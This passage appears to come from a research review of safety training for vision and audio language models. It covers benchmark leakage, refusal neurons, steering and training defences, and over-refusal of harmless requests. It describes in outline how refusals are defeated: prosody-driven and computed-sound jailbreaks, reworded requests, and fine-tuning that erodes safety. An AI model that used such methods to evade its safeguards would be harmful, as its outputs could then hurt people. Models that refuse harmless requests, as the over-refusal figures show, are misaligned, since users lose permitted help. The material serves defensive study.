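Hu and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 harmful text questions with safe replies from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 1,000 harmless questions with ordinary answers, matching the size of VLGuard. On SafeBench, another name for FigStep's question set, 96.4% of the text-trained model's replies were safe, compared with 99.2% after VLGuard tuning. On VLSafe, whose images are harmless, 99.6% of replies were safe after text training, compared with 96.0% after VLGuard tuning.

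Much of the disagreement over FigStep comes from how the two teams posed the requests. FigStep's pictures normally come with neutral text, but in Hu and colleagues' version the text often repeated the harmful phrase, so a model could refuse without reading the picture.

That doesn't explain why text training also failed when Zong and colleagues paired harmful written requests with harmless images. The likely cause is the 5,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA's training data, which consists mostly of questions about images. Nearly every example with an image therefore ended in an answer, while every refusal was to a request without an image. A model could fit this data by refusing harmful text only when there is no image. Hu and colleagues used only text for both refusals and answers, so their data couldn't teach this rule. Kumar and colleagues did the same, and their ordinary fine-tuning stopped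 most image attacks. Zong and colleagues could have tested this explanation by combining the text safety data with Alpaca's text instructions, but they report results with Alpaca only for VLGuard.

Zong and colleagues also judged replies differently, using phrase matching where Hu and colleagues used Llama Guard 3. Phrase matching counted the untuned LLaVA as answering 90.4% of FigStep's requests, while Llama Guard rated 50.6% of its replies to the reworded version as safe. Some of the 87.0% of replies that phrase matching still counted as answers after text training may therefore have been harmless rambling. But the same phrase matching counted no answers after training on VLGuard, so the choice of judge can't explain the gap between the two kinds of training.

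### Visual leakage

Hu and colleagues call the flaw in these benchmarks visual safety information leakage, or visual leakage for short. Let J be a judge that classifies a request as safe or unsafe, T the text and I the image. An unsafe pair has visual leakage if

$$J(T, I) = J(T) = \text{unsafe}$$

The judge reaches the same verdict without the image, so a refusal doesn't show that the model understood the image. For a benchmark of N pairs, the researchers measured

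$$R_1 = \frac{\#\{i : J(T_i, I_i) = \text{unsafe}\}}{N}, \qquad R_2 = \frac{\#\{i : J(T_i, I_i) = J(T_i) = \text{unsafe}\}}{N}$$

The difference, R₁ − R₂, is the share of pairs that are harmful only with the image.

| Benchmark | Harmful only with the image, by Llama Guard 3 Vision | Harmful only with the image, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBench (FigStep's questions) | 0.40 | 4.95 |
| JailBreakV-28K sample, original questions | 0.36 | 3.57 |
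| HarmBench, multimodal part | 0.91 | 4.36 |
| VLSafe | 0.27 | 0.00 |

*In percent of all pairs.*

With Llama Guard 3 Vision as the judge, under 1% of the pairs in each benchmark needed the image. However, this judge seems to make little use of images, which would lead it to overestimate leakage. When Hu and colleagues later had it assess 100 unsafe replies to requests without leakage, it identified only 5, while GPT-4o identified 84. GPT-4o's figures are therefore more trustworthy, and the share was still below 5% with GPT-4o as the judge.

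In one of the paper's examples of removing the leak, a picture shows a cannabis plant and the text asks how to grow marijuana for a high profit. The text alone reveals the topic, so J(T) is already unsafe. Hu and colleagues change the text to ask how to grow "this plant" for a good harvest. The new text is harmless by itself or with a picture of a tomato plant, but with the original picture it still asks for the same help. A model now has to recognise the plant and connect it to the text to identify the request as unsafe.

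Newer benchmarks have related problems. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, tested whether the safe and unsafe labels in six benchmarks could be predicted without understanding the images. In one test, they removed the image and had 14 open models rate the request alone. On HoliSafe, the median model rated a random unsafe case as riskier than a random safe one 83% of the time, about as often as models did with the image.

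Another test used only properties of the image files. In the chat part of MSSBench, the unsafe images tend to be larger. A rule that calls any image over 640 pixels on its longest side unsafe was right 82.3% of the time, matching or beating six of seven commercial models. A high score there is therefore weak evidence of visual understanding, though this doesn't show that the models used image size. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the rule with 88.4%, and it scored 92.0% on a corrected subset where the rule performs at chance.

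### Building a benchmark without the leak

VLSBench has 2,241 pairs in six categories, including violence, self-harm and privacy. Hu and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. They produced harmful requests in two ways. GPT-4o wrote some, along with image descriptions, from a list of risky objects and scenes. Qwen2-VL-72B wrote others about existing pictures.
2. GPT-4o rewrote each request to remove the harmful content, then discarded versions that still gave it away or had lost the original meaning.
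3. An image generator turned the descriptions into pictures. Qwen2-VL-72B checked each picture and revised the prompt for up to three rounds if the danger wasn't visible.
4. GPT-4o removed pairs that didn't match or weren't harmful, and people reviewed the rest.

About 63% of the 1,957 distinct images are generated. Some images show an obvious danger, while others are harmless until combined with the request. GPT-4o also judged the replies, counting a reply as safe if it refused or gave a suitable warning. It agreed with human reviewers on all 50 refusals, 42 of 50 warnings and 44 of 50 unsafe replies.

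The table compares VLSBench with three older benchmarks. The MM-SafetyBench figures average a text-only version and three kinds of image.

| Model and training | SafeBench | VLSafe | MM-SafetyBench | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 50.6 | 25.3 | 32.8 | 6.6 |
| with VLGuard | 99.2 | 96.0 | 87.5 | 21.3 |
| with text fine-tuning | 96.4 | 99.6 | 62.5 | 14.0 |
| with SPA-VL, DPO | 96.6 | 99.9 | 68.6 | 27.0 |
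| with SPA-VL, images removed, DPO | 90.6 | 98.0 | not tested | 14.0 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 64.6 | 50.0 | 34.7 | 8.7 |
| with VLGuard | 99.0 | 98.0 | 88.0 | 28.0 |
| with text fine-tuning | 97.8 | 99.9 | 61.0 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87.2 | 77.5 | 40.5 | 13.8 |
| with VLGuard | 100.0 | 99.2 | 94.5 | 78.4 |
| with text fine-tuning | 98.8 | 99.9 | 75.3 | 67.4 |

*Percentage of safe replies. The paper prints an average of 66.45 for the text-trained 7B LLaVA on MM-SafetyBench, but its four results average 62.45.*

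The two SPA-VL rows give the fairest comparison, because they use the same questions and replies and differ only in whether the images are included. Removing the images cut the gain from 20 points to 7 on VLSBench and from 46 to 40 on SafeBench. The images therefore mattered most where the text did not reveal the harm, as Hu and colleagues argue.

Text training still helped on VLSBench, especially for Qwen2-VL, the newer model. It raised Qwen2-VL's rate of safe replies by 54 points, compared with 65 for VLGuard. For the two LLaVA models, the gain was only a third to a half of VLGuard's. One possible reason is that Qwen2-VL understands pictures better, so it recognizes harm in more of them and can refuse.

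Alternatively, Qwen2-VL may have become cautious about everything. VLSBench contains no harmless requests, so it can't show whether the model refuses those too, and Hu and colleagues report no separate test of over-refusal. The same doubt applies to VLGuard's 78.4%. In *One Model, Two Modes* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), VLGuard tuning made Qwen3.5-4B much safer, but the share of MOSSBench's harmless requests that the model answered both with and without reasoning fell from 86.5% to 3.7%.

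MM-SafetyBench falls between these extremes because many of its images contain the harmful phrase as readable text. When the image contained only that phrase, text training raised the 7B LLaVA's safe replies from 19.7% to 62.4%, while VLGuard raised them to 95.2%. Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to wording, because most of the benchmark's requests mention what "the image shows" and the text training data has no similar wording. If they are right, rewording the text examples could close some of the gap without adding any images.

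Among commercial models from 2024, GPT-4o replied safely to 21.4% of VLSBench prompts, Gemini-1.5-Pro to 49.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 94.7%. Hu and colleagues suspect that Claude's score came partly from a safety check that runs before the model answers. More recent open models still have trouble when the harm is in the image. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* that Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely 98.3% of the time when the text expressed the harm, but only 53.3% when the image did. *CSR-Bench* (2026) also reports that safety decisions are less stable when they depend on visual evidence.

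### Hard to see, or hard to infer?

Removing the leak moves the harm into the image and also turns an explicit request into an implied one. A model might then fail because its refusals don't work on images, or because it doesn't recognise implied harm in any form.

Hu and colleagues ran a small experiment that helps separate these explanations. They took 200 VLSBench requests and replaced each picture with a short caption from GPT-4o, so that all the information was in text. Qwen2-VL-7B's share of safe replies rose only from 16.0% to 22.5%, and InternVL2.5-8B's fell from 17.0% to 11.5%. Two text models given the same captions did little better, at 22.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and 33.5% for Llama-3.1-8B.

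So images are only part of what makes VLSBench difficult. Even text models with their original safety training missed at least two thirds of these cases when given a caption describing the scene. Some captions may have left out the dangerous detail, and all four models are from 2024. Still, the result suggests that ordinary text safety data lacks more than images. It teaches models to refuse requests that name the harm, but has few examples in which they must infer the harm from context.

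This also makes Xiao and colleagues' comparison harder to interpret, because their harmful texts were explicit while the matching image requests were worded innocently. The 45-point gap therefore combines the effect of using an image with the effect of leaving the harm implied.

Xiao and colleagues read 200 of Qwen3-VL-8B's unsafe replies, half to VLSBench and half to SIUO. In 37% of them, the model ignored the dangerous part of the image. In the other 63%, it dealt with that part but didn't treat it as a safety matter. In one case, it identified an object as a firearm and then gave general advice on swapping its parts. More training in recognising objects wouldn't fix that reply, but training the model to connect what it sees with a reason for caution might, and it could perhaps learn that from text.

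### Do images and text share a refusal mechanism?

Training on text can change how a model handles images only if the model uses some of the same internal components for both. Li and colleagues looked for shared components in ten models with 2 to 32 billion weights. They defined a neuron as one number in a layer's activations, and a safety neuron as one that helps cause refusals.

They first used probes to narrow about a million neurons in each model to roughly 2,000 whose activity differed between refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. They then took the top candidates one at a time and replaced each neuron's activation with its average on harmless requests. They counted a neuron as confirmed if this lowered the chance of a refusal clearly more than the same change to randomly chosen neurons did. Because other neurons can take over when one stops working, they switched off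 the confirmed neurons and repeated the search twice.

Using harmful text, the researchers found 48 to 130 safety neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total. Using harmful pictures with a neutral question, they found 0 to 9. They then switched off each set and tested the models on new requests.

| Request | Refused before | Change without text neurons | Change without visual neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
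| Harmful text, with or without an image | 92 | −43 | about +1 |
| Neutral text, harmful picture | 65 | −20 | +5 |

*Average refusal rate in percent and changes in percentage points. The last column covers the eight models in which the search found visual neurons.*

Li and colleagues conclude that refusals depend mainly on a pathway for text, and that closing the gap will probably require training on visual representations directly. But in their results, refusals of text and pictures partly depend on the same neurons. Switching off neurons found using only text reduced refusals of harmful pictures in nine of the ten models, and removed about 30% of those refusals on average. Text training that strengthens these neurons could therefore help with pictures too, though most of the picture refusals remain unexplained.

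The evidence for a separate and more widely spread visual mechanism is weaker. The search can only find neurons behind refusals that happen, and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused only 5.7% of the harmful pictures used in the search, so there were few refusals to work with. More than four fifths of those pictures came from one dataset. The visual neurons affected refusals of similar pictures by a median of 17 points, but the effect mostly disappeared on new pictures, so the neurons may respond to features of that dataset.

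Li and colleagues also report that text safety occupies about 5 directions in a model's activations and visual safety at least 50. Yet in Qwen2.5-VL, removing the 5 text directions lowered refusals by only 5 points. For images, removing 5 directions lowered refusals by 22 points more than removing random ones did, and with 50 directions that gap was 28 points. The 6-point difference is much smaller than "5 against 50" suggests.

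Li and colleagues also claim that refusal depends primarily on the text, not the image. Zhang and colleagues call this incorrect, because in their blank-image experiment, adding a blank image shifted the refusal threshold in most model settings. A single ordinary photograph had much the same effect, while neutral text of the same length mostly didn't. The choice of requests may explain the disagreement. Li and colleagues kept only harmful requests that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text, which left little room for an image to change the outcome, whereas Zhang and colleagues included many borderline requests. Zhang and colleagues' result means that a refusal threshold set by training on text alone may shift when a user attaches an image.

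Experiments that steer activations, such as those with MARS by D'Incà and colleagues, also suggest that text and images share part of the refusal mechanism. Xiao and colleagues took a model's average activation on harmful texts it refused and subtracted its average on risky image requests it failed to refuse. Adding the resulting direction made the model more likely to refuse the image requests. At some layers, it affected these requests much more than harmless image questions. However, calculating the direction requires risky images, so the method isn't text-only.

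Small models also seem able to recognise danger in a picture when asked to look for it. VSCBench pairs the same request with a safe and an unsafe scene, so the text gives no clue. Barrios and Barrios found that ten of their 14 open models ranked a random unsafe case above a safe one at least 77% of the time. However, the two models that were best at ranking MSSBench's chat scenes gave almost the same answers for safe and unsafe scenes when they weren't told to assess safety. When a user on a railway track asked for camera settings to photograph moving trains, both models explained the settings without mentioning the track.

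### What text training can cover

Text training should work well when the written request is harmful and the image adds nothing. The main condition is that the training data doesn't teach the model to answer whenever an image is present, as Zong and colleagues' mixture may have done. Adding some refusals with harmless or random images would be an easy precaution.

Training on text alone partly works against harmful words inside an image. It helps if the model can read the words and treat them as part of the request, which recent models can probably do better than LLaVA could. It is less certain to help when a harmful picture comes with a neutral request. The neuron study and MARS suggest that training on text could strengthen some of those refusals, but neither tested such training.

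Standard text safety data can't be expected to cover harm that arises only from combining an innocent request with an image. Adding images to the training data doesn't guarantee success either. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) tested models trained on VLGuard, SPA-VL and MIS for their handling of everyday dangers and found only limited gains. SPA-VL was the only dataset that helped every model, and it improved Qwen2.5-VL by only about one point.

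Safety tests need to include images, whatever data a developer trains on. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a model that had learned harmful behaviour from image data got a misalignment score of 71 on questions with images, but only 41 on text.

It is unknown whether better text data could replace images. An experiment could settle this by training separate copies of one model on three versions of the same examples. The first version would state the harm openly in text, the second would pair an innocent request with a caption of a picture, and the third would pair the same request with the picture itself. Each harmful example would need a harmless twin with the same request. All three versions would need the same replies, number of examples and share of refusals, along with the same ordinary examples, some with images and some without. Wu and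 colleagues' pairs, in which only the image differs, could supply most of the material once someone had captioned the images.

The test would use new pairs of the same kind and count how many harmful requests the model refused and how many harmless ones it answered. If training on captions worked as well as training on pictures, developers could fix most visual failures with text, as long as the text included implied harm. If pictures worked much better, the model would need to learn something about images that it couldn't learn from captions, and collecting harmful images would be worth the effort. If neither worked better than openly harmful text, the model's main problem would be inferring danger, which a small round of refusal training would probably not fix.

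## Do the results for images hold for audio?

A spoken request contains the same words as a typed one, so a backbone's text refusals should carry over to speech more easily than to images, and they largely do. Recent audio models refuse most harmful requests read aloud, and fine-tuning on harmless data weakens their refusals much as it does in text and image models. Only a few teams have tested repairs for audio models, and their results differ on how much harmless speech the repaired models refuse.

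### What sound adds

The way a harmful request is spoken may affect whether a model refuses it, but two studies of Qwen2-Audio, an open model from 2024, found effects of different sizes. *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (Qian and Li, 2026) kept the words of 95 harmful requests fixed and changed only the delivery. The model complied with 4 of them in a neutral voice and with as many as 38 in another. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found almost no effect from accents, raised volume or laughter, with 2 harmful answers to 150 altered clips. Baseline compliance was low in both studies, so the kinds of delivery they tested probably explain the difference.

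Sound also carries meaning without words. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) combined 500 requests that sound harmful with background noise that makes them innocent, such as the sounds of an emergency response. Twelve models refused between 17.8% and 66.2% of these clips. Every model refused fewer when it also got a written description of the background, so they had made too little use of the sound itself. The speaker's voice also affected refusals, but differently across models. Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% of the requests in a male voice and 41.8% in a female one. A model that learned to trust the background would have a new weakness, since anyone can play a recording behind a harmful request. The benchmark doesn't test for this.

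The third difference is that safety data is scarce for audio. In *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) found no audio equivalent of VLGuard, so they used a speech synthesiser to read out text questions. Most safety tests for audio are made from text in the same way. The table lists the main tests, with the sizes used by Lin and colleagues and by Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) in *AEGIS*.

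| Test | Size | What the clips contain |
|---|---|---|
| Figstep-audio | 250 pairs | harmful questions, each with a harmless twin in similar words |
| AdvBench-audio | 520 pairs | harmful instructions, each with a harmless twin |
| SORRY-Bench-audio | 440 | harmful requests on 44 topics |
| AJailBench | about 1,500 | harmful requests, some with distorted sound |
| JALMBench (two parts) | 946 | disguised or multilingual harmful requests |
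| SACRED-Bench (one part) | 1,364 | harmful requests within a conversation |
| AOR-Bench | 3,000 | harmless requests that sound harmful, in varied voices |

In all the harmful sets listed here, the harm is in the words, so a model could do well by in effect transcribing the speech and applying its text refusals. This flaw is similar to visual leakage. AOR-Bench requires a model to interpret sound, but only to recognise that a request is harmless.

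### Harmless training weakens refusals in audio too

Roh and colleagues fine-tuned three finished audio models on harmless spoken questions, as a company might do to adapt a model to its customers. They trained the backbones with LoRA and left the audio encoders unchanged. Their main dataset, SD-QA, has about 6,000 factual questions spoken in 11 English accents.

They suspected that harmless clips would do more damage the more they resembled harmful ones. If e_i is an encoder's vector for a harmless clip and e_j its vector for a harmful one, the distance they used is

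$$d(i) = \min_j \big[1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\big]$$

They measured distance with each model's own encoder, with a text encoder that compared the meaning of transcripts, and with an encoder that compared sound, mainly voice and recording conditions. They then trained on the closest clips, the farthest clips or a random selection.

| Model | Before | Random | Closest, own encoder | Closest in meaning | Closest in sound | Farthest in meaning |
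|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio-7B | 4.6 | 5.4 | 58.1 | 87.1 | 34.6 | 3.3 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7 | 13.9 | 14.8 | 20.2 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.2 | 5.2 | 30.1 | 9.4 | 23.5 | 5.2 |

*Percentage of AdvBench's spoken requests that got harmful answers after training on a quarter of SD-QA. A classifier judged the replies.*

The damaging clips were ordinary quiz questions. In one encoder, a question about the polio vaccine lay closest to a request for hacking instructions. The kind of closeness that did the most damage varied by model, which Roh and colleagues attribute to differences in how encoders and projectors process sound.

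The exact figures vary erratically. With random clips, Kimi-Audio's rate was 5.4% after training on a quarter of the data, 2.9% after half and 32.7% after three quarters. Adding café noise to the clips closest in meaning cut its rate from 87.1% to 1.0%. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the paper lists identical scores for the random and farthest quarters on both of its benchmarks, which may be a copying error. The study is convincing evidence that training on harmless audio can weaken refusals, but its figures don't reliably predict how much a particular dataset will weaken them.

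Training on data with written-out reasoning raised the AdvBench rate by less than one point in both models tested. Training on school maths problems did similarly little harm in Cao and colleagues' text experiments.

### Does detection of harm survive?

Roh and colleagues conclude that their trained models still detect harm but stop refusing. They measured the models' activations along a refusal direction, which they calculated from requests each original model had refused and requests it had answered. In a late layer of Audio Flamingo 3, the average value fell from about 186 to 8 after the audio training that weakened refusals most. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it fell from about 310 to 37 after training on the quarter of the data closest in meaning. These drops are fairly clear evidence that the training suppressed refusal, although Qwen2.5-Omni's direction was calculated from 519 refused requests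 and only one answered request.

The evidence that the backbones still recognise harm is more indirect. The researchers didn't probe for this, but the encoders didn't change, so each backbone receives the same information about a clip as before. Better evidence comes from adding a written instruction to refuse harmful requests, which the researchers tried on one weakened version of each model. It cut the AdvBench rates from 65.6% (Kimi-Audio), 24.4% (Audio Flamingo 3) and 30.1% (Qwen2.5-Omni) to 0.6% or less. But the test used only harmful requests, so the models may have refused everything. In Lin and colleagues' tests, one such instruction raised Qwen2-Audio's refusals of harmless twins from 21.6% to 63.6%.

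Liao and colleagues probed the backbones of six models without any added defence. They trained linear classifiers to separate harmful clips that the models had answered unsafely from harmless clips they had answered safely. The classifiers could tell the two sets apart in the middle and late layers, while the probability of starting a refusal stayed near zero. This matches what Cao and colleagues found in text models. But if the two sets of clips also sounded different, the classifiers may have picked up on that as well as on harm.

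*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* tested how much Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals depend on the direction that separates harmful from harmless speech at several layers. At layer 8, this direction separated the two almost perfectly, but removing it barely changed the model's tendency to refuse. Removing the equivalent direction at layer 16 had about 70 times the effect. A direction calculated from typed requests had 99% as much effect on spoken requests as one calculated from speech, which is close to what MARS and MMAligner found for images. The layer 16 effect shrank by about three quarters when the comparison used more naturally phrased harmless prompts, so part of it came from wording.

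### RRS: pushing harmful and harmless speech apart

Reshaping Representation Space (RRS), by Yang, Qu and colleagues, trains a model's activations rather than its replies, so the training questions need no target replies. The training set has 700 harmful questions from BeaverTails, a text safety dataset, and 700 harmless versions that GPT-4-Turbo made by changing one to three words in each. For example, a question about teaching a dog to kill cats becomes one about teaching it to befriend them.

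The method acts on V, the final activation from which the model predicts the first word of its reply. Qwen models usually begin a refusal with "I". Some of the models didn't refuse the harmful questions, so the researchers added a written note telling them to refuse, which gave the activation Ṽ. The average difference from the harmless versions is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[\tilde V_0(x_n^{\text{harm}}) - V_0(x_n^{\text{safe}})\big]$$

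where the subscript 0 marks the original model. They kept only the components of Δ that most increase the score for "I" and set the rest to zero, which gives Δ_s. Training then minimises

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{\text{harm}}\big\|V_\theta(x) - [V_0(x)+\Delta_s]\big\|^2 + \sum_{\text{safe}}\big\|V_\theta(x) - [V_0(x)-\Delta_s]\big\|^2 + \|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$$

The first term moves harmful questions towards refusal, the second moves harmless ones away from it, and the third limits how far the weights change. Training used LoRA and took about 35 minutes on two A100 processors.

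| Model and training | Harmful speech with written prompt | Harmful speech alone | Harmless refused | Chat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 56.7 | – | 1.1 | 6.03 |
| First-word fine-tuning | 7.6 | – | 7.8 | 5.56 |
| RRS | 7.5 | – | 2.5 | 5.43 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 28.1 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 6.86 |
| First-word fine-tuning | 2.6 | 1.3 | 10.1 | 6.83 |
| RRS | 5.9 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 6.83 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 10.0 | 8.6 | 1.7 | 5.59 |
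| First-word fine-tuning | 2.2 | 1.5 | 6.2 | 5.24 |
| RRS | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 5.53 |

*Attack success and over-refusal in percent. The chat score, out of 10, is from AIR-Bench, a test of general audio ability. Qwen-Audio doesn't accept speech alone.*

"First-word fine-tuning" trains the model on only the first word of each reply, using the same 1,400 questions, and was the best of the four supervised methods the team compared. RRS stopped about as many attacks as first-word fine-tuning on two of the three models and refused far less harmless speech on all three. But the team compared several settings for how many components to keep, apparently on the same benchmark used for the final results, so the results may look slightly better than they should.

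The supervised runs also support an idea from text and image research: harmless training examples worded like harmful ones reduce over-refusal, as Xue and colleagues found for text. When the team replaced the reworded questions with unrelated harmless ones, first-word fine-tuning made Qwen-Audio refuse 18.1% of harmless questions instead of 7.8%, and Qwen2-Audio 16.6% instead of 10.1%.

Ordinary fine-tuning on 1,400 spoken questions with full replies did not reproduce VLGuard's main result. It raised Qwen2.5-Omni's attack success rate from 10.0% to 34.0%. The experiment didn't closely replicate VLGuard, however, because the team drew its examples at random from replies that BeaverTails labels safe, which aren't necessarily all refusals. In contrast, Kumar and colleagues' text-only fine-tuning nearly eliminated harmful answers to plainly spoken requests. Ordinary fine-tuning can evidently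 work for speech, but the results depend heavily on the choice of examples.

### SARSteer: steering without training

SARSteer changes a model's activations while the model answers and leaves its weights unchanged. Lin and colleagues ran 100 harmful spoken questions through the model twice, once normally and once with a written refusal sentence added. The difference between the average activations in the two runs is a refusal direction, v. Although the refusal sentence is text, calculating v requires harmful speech, unlike calculating the direction in MARS.

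Adding v to every request would make the model refuse harmless ones too. Lin and colleagues therefore collected activations for 100 harmless questions and found the ten directions along which these vary most, using principal component analysis. With those directions as the columns of U, and I as the identity matrix, the correction is

$$v_\perp = (I - UU^{\top})\,v, \qquad h' = h + 0.1\,v_\perp$$

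The first step removes the part of v that overlaps with the main variation among harmless requests. It may miss features that all harmless requests share, since these can vary little between requests. Preparation took 266 seconds, and each answer needs only one extra vector addition per layer and token.

Lin and colleagues report harmless refusals separately for only three of the five models below. For the other two they give a balanced score:

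$$\text{BRR} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[R_{\text{harm}} + (1 - R_{\text{safe}})\big]$$

where R_harm and R_safe are the shares of harmful and harmless requests refused. Qwen2-Audio scored 79.95% with SARSteer, so R_harm was 59.9 points higher than R_safe. As R_harm can't exceed 100%, R_safe could be anything up to 40.1%.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6 → 10.8 | 21.6 → at most 40.1 |
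| Kimi-Audio | 15.6 → 10.0 | at most 77.2 → at most 22.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 42.0 → 31.2 | 0.0 → 0.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 7.2 → 5.2 | 1.0 → 1.6 |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 34.0 → 30.0 | 0.4 → 0.8 |

*On Figstep-audio, in percent. The upper limits follow from the balanced scores.*

The newer models' refusals of harmless speech barely increased, but their safety also improved much less. The general chat score stayed about the same for Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio.

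Lin and colleagues say they needed a new method because steering along the difference between harmful and harmless speech fails, but only one of their two tests supports this. In the first, they added the average for harmless speech minus the average for harmful speech, and harmful answers from Qwen2-Audio rose from 51.6% to 84.0%. Adding this difference should suppress refusals, because Arditi and colleagues produced refusals in text models by adding the opposite one. The second test used refused minus answered requests, which should have increased refusals. Harmful answers still rose to 90.8%, so steering on speech may well be difficult.

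### Training and steering on the same model

Two teams have compared RRS with SARSteer on Qwen2-Audio. In Lin and colleagues' test, RRS did not help on Figstep-audio (52.4%, against 51.6% with no defence) and took 1,145 seconds. But they trained it on only 100 samples instead of 1,400, so the result mainly suggests that RRS needs more data than SARSteer.

Liao and colleagues gave both methods the same data as their own repair, AEGIS, which combines training with a decision at inference. A small network reads the activation h_m in a middle layer and outputs a risk score g between 0 and 1. The score controls LoRA corrections in later layers:

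$$g = \sigma\big(f(h_m)\big), \qquad h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha\, g\, B_\ell A_\ell h_\ell$$

f is the small network, and A and B are the thin LoRA matrices. The corrections stay off below a set risk threshold. Above it, AEGIS increases α until the reply meets a refusal criterion. Because g changes with every request, a developer can't merge the corrections into the original weights, as they could with ordinary LoRA.

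| Defence | AJailBench | JALMBench | SACRED-Bench | Harmless refused (spoken XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 16.7 | 42.5 | 36.8 |
| RRS | 11.6 | 26.3 | 38.7 | 48.1 |
| SARSteer | 4.4 | 6.1 | 26.9 | 78.4 |
| Speech recognition first | 12.2 | 31.1 | 3.2 | 38.2 |
| AEGIS | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 42.1 |

*Unsafe replies and refusals from Qwen2-Audio, in percent. AEGIS had no training examples from the benchmark being tested. The last column adds each reported change to the starting rate.*

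SARSteer stopped more attacks than RRS in both comparisons, but here it made the model refuse more than three quarters of the harmless requests. Neither method was tested in the setting it was designed for. RRS was designed for plain questions and relied on closely reworded harmless versions of harmful ones, which this training data lacked. SARSteer may need a different strength or different harmless examples for each dataset. A simple preprocessing step with speech recognition almost eliminated unsafe replies to the conversations in SACRED-Bench, with little increase in over-refusal, but nearly doubled unsafe replies on JALMBench.

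AEGIS did best, though its designers also chose the data and the tests. Across all six models, it cut unsafe replies from 17.9% to 0.4% when training included examples from the tested benchmark, and to 2.6% when it didn't. With those examples included, refusals of harmless speech rose by 6.3 points on average. For Gemma 4 E4B the rate almost doubled, from 10.8% to 21.2%, though Liao and colleagues call the average increase marginal. The risk score clearly helps limit these refusals. Without it, the same late-layer corrections raised Qwen2-Audio's refusals of harmless speech by 21.9 points instead of 5.3. This is consistent with the argument for judging a request before answering it, as CASA does.

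Final rates aren't comparable between these papers because the starting rates differ so much. Before any repair, Qwen2-Audio refused 1.3% of harmless questions in Yang, Qu and colleagues' test, 17.8% in AOR-Bench, 21.6% of Figstep-audio's harmless twins and 36.8% of spoken XSTest. The tests vary in difficulty, and Lin and colleagues used a phrase list that counts any reply containing "avoid" as a refusal, even a helpful answer with a caution. Estimates of harm also vary. Qwen2-Audio's attack success rate was 48.8% on AJailBench, as scored by Lin and colleagues' judge, and 12.6% in Liao and colleagues' test, as scored by Llama-Guard.

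### Rebellion: training against the worst disturbance

An attacker who has a model's weights can compute a sound that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model more likely to answer. Computed images got past VLGuard in a similar way. Huang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (*Rebellion*, 2025) found that such sounds slightly shift the model's activations, and they trained Qwen2-Audio to refuse harmful requests even under the worst shift of a given size.

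They used 1,000 harmful questions with safe reasoning and answers, plus 2,000 ordinary examples, half of them school maths problems, and converted the questions to speech. The training objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\ \beta\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta,\epsilon) + (1-\beta)\,L_{\text{answer}}(\theta)$$

where L_safe is the loss for reasoning safely about harmful questions and ε is a disturbance added to the activations. The inner step looks for the disturbance that damages safety most, and the outer step trains the model to withstand it. Finding the exact worst case would take too long, so Rebellion approximates it with a single step along the gradient:

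$$\epsilon^{*} = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{safe}}}{\|\nabla L_{\text{safe}}\|}$$

The team set β to 0.5 and ρ to 10. Each Rebellion update needs three gradient calculations instead of the two in the team's ordinary reasoning training, so Rebellion should take roughly 50% more computation.

| Training of Qwen2-Audio | Plain requests | Reworded requests | 3 seconds of computed sound | 12 seconds of computed sound | Maths accuracy |
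|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 68.6 | 90.0 | – | 5.4 |
| Ordinary reasoning training | 0.0 | 50.6 | 26.3 | 90.0 | 36.3 |
| Rebellion | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 32.5 | 36.3 |

*Harmful replies and accuracy, in percent.*

After ordinary reasoning training, the model answered none of the plain harmful requests but half of the reworded ones. *Safety Mirage* found a similar gap after VLGuard tuning. However, in Huang and colleagues' study, the untrained model was also far more vulnerable to reworded requests than to plain ones, and they didn't look for cues in their training data.

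With the longest computed sound, 65% of the Rebellion model's replies began by agreeing to help, but only 32.5% were harmful. In one example from the paper, the model agrees at first, then reasons about the request and refuses. SafetyReminder reports similar late warnings in vision-language models.

Huang and colleagues measured accuracy on maths and biology questions but not refusals of harmless speech. They also designed the training to handle disturbances inside the model and didn't test it with background noise such as traffic or other voices.

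### Image findings without an audio test

The audio studies support three conclusions from work on text and images: harmless training can weaken refusals, a refusal direction from text still works on another modality, and closely matched harmless examples reduce over-refusal. The studies did not directly test several other conclusions, including whether a silent clip shifts a model's threshold for refusing, as a blank image does, whether refusals depend on the opening words of the training requests, and how many safety examples are needed to repair a model through training. SEA's good results on Qwen2-Audio suggest that artificial embeddings can replace recorded speech, but Yang, Qu and colleagues note that SEA lowered the model's general chat score.

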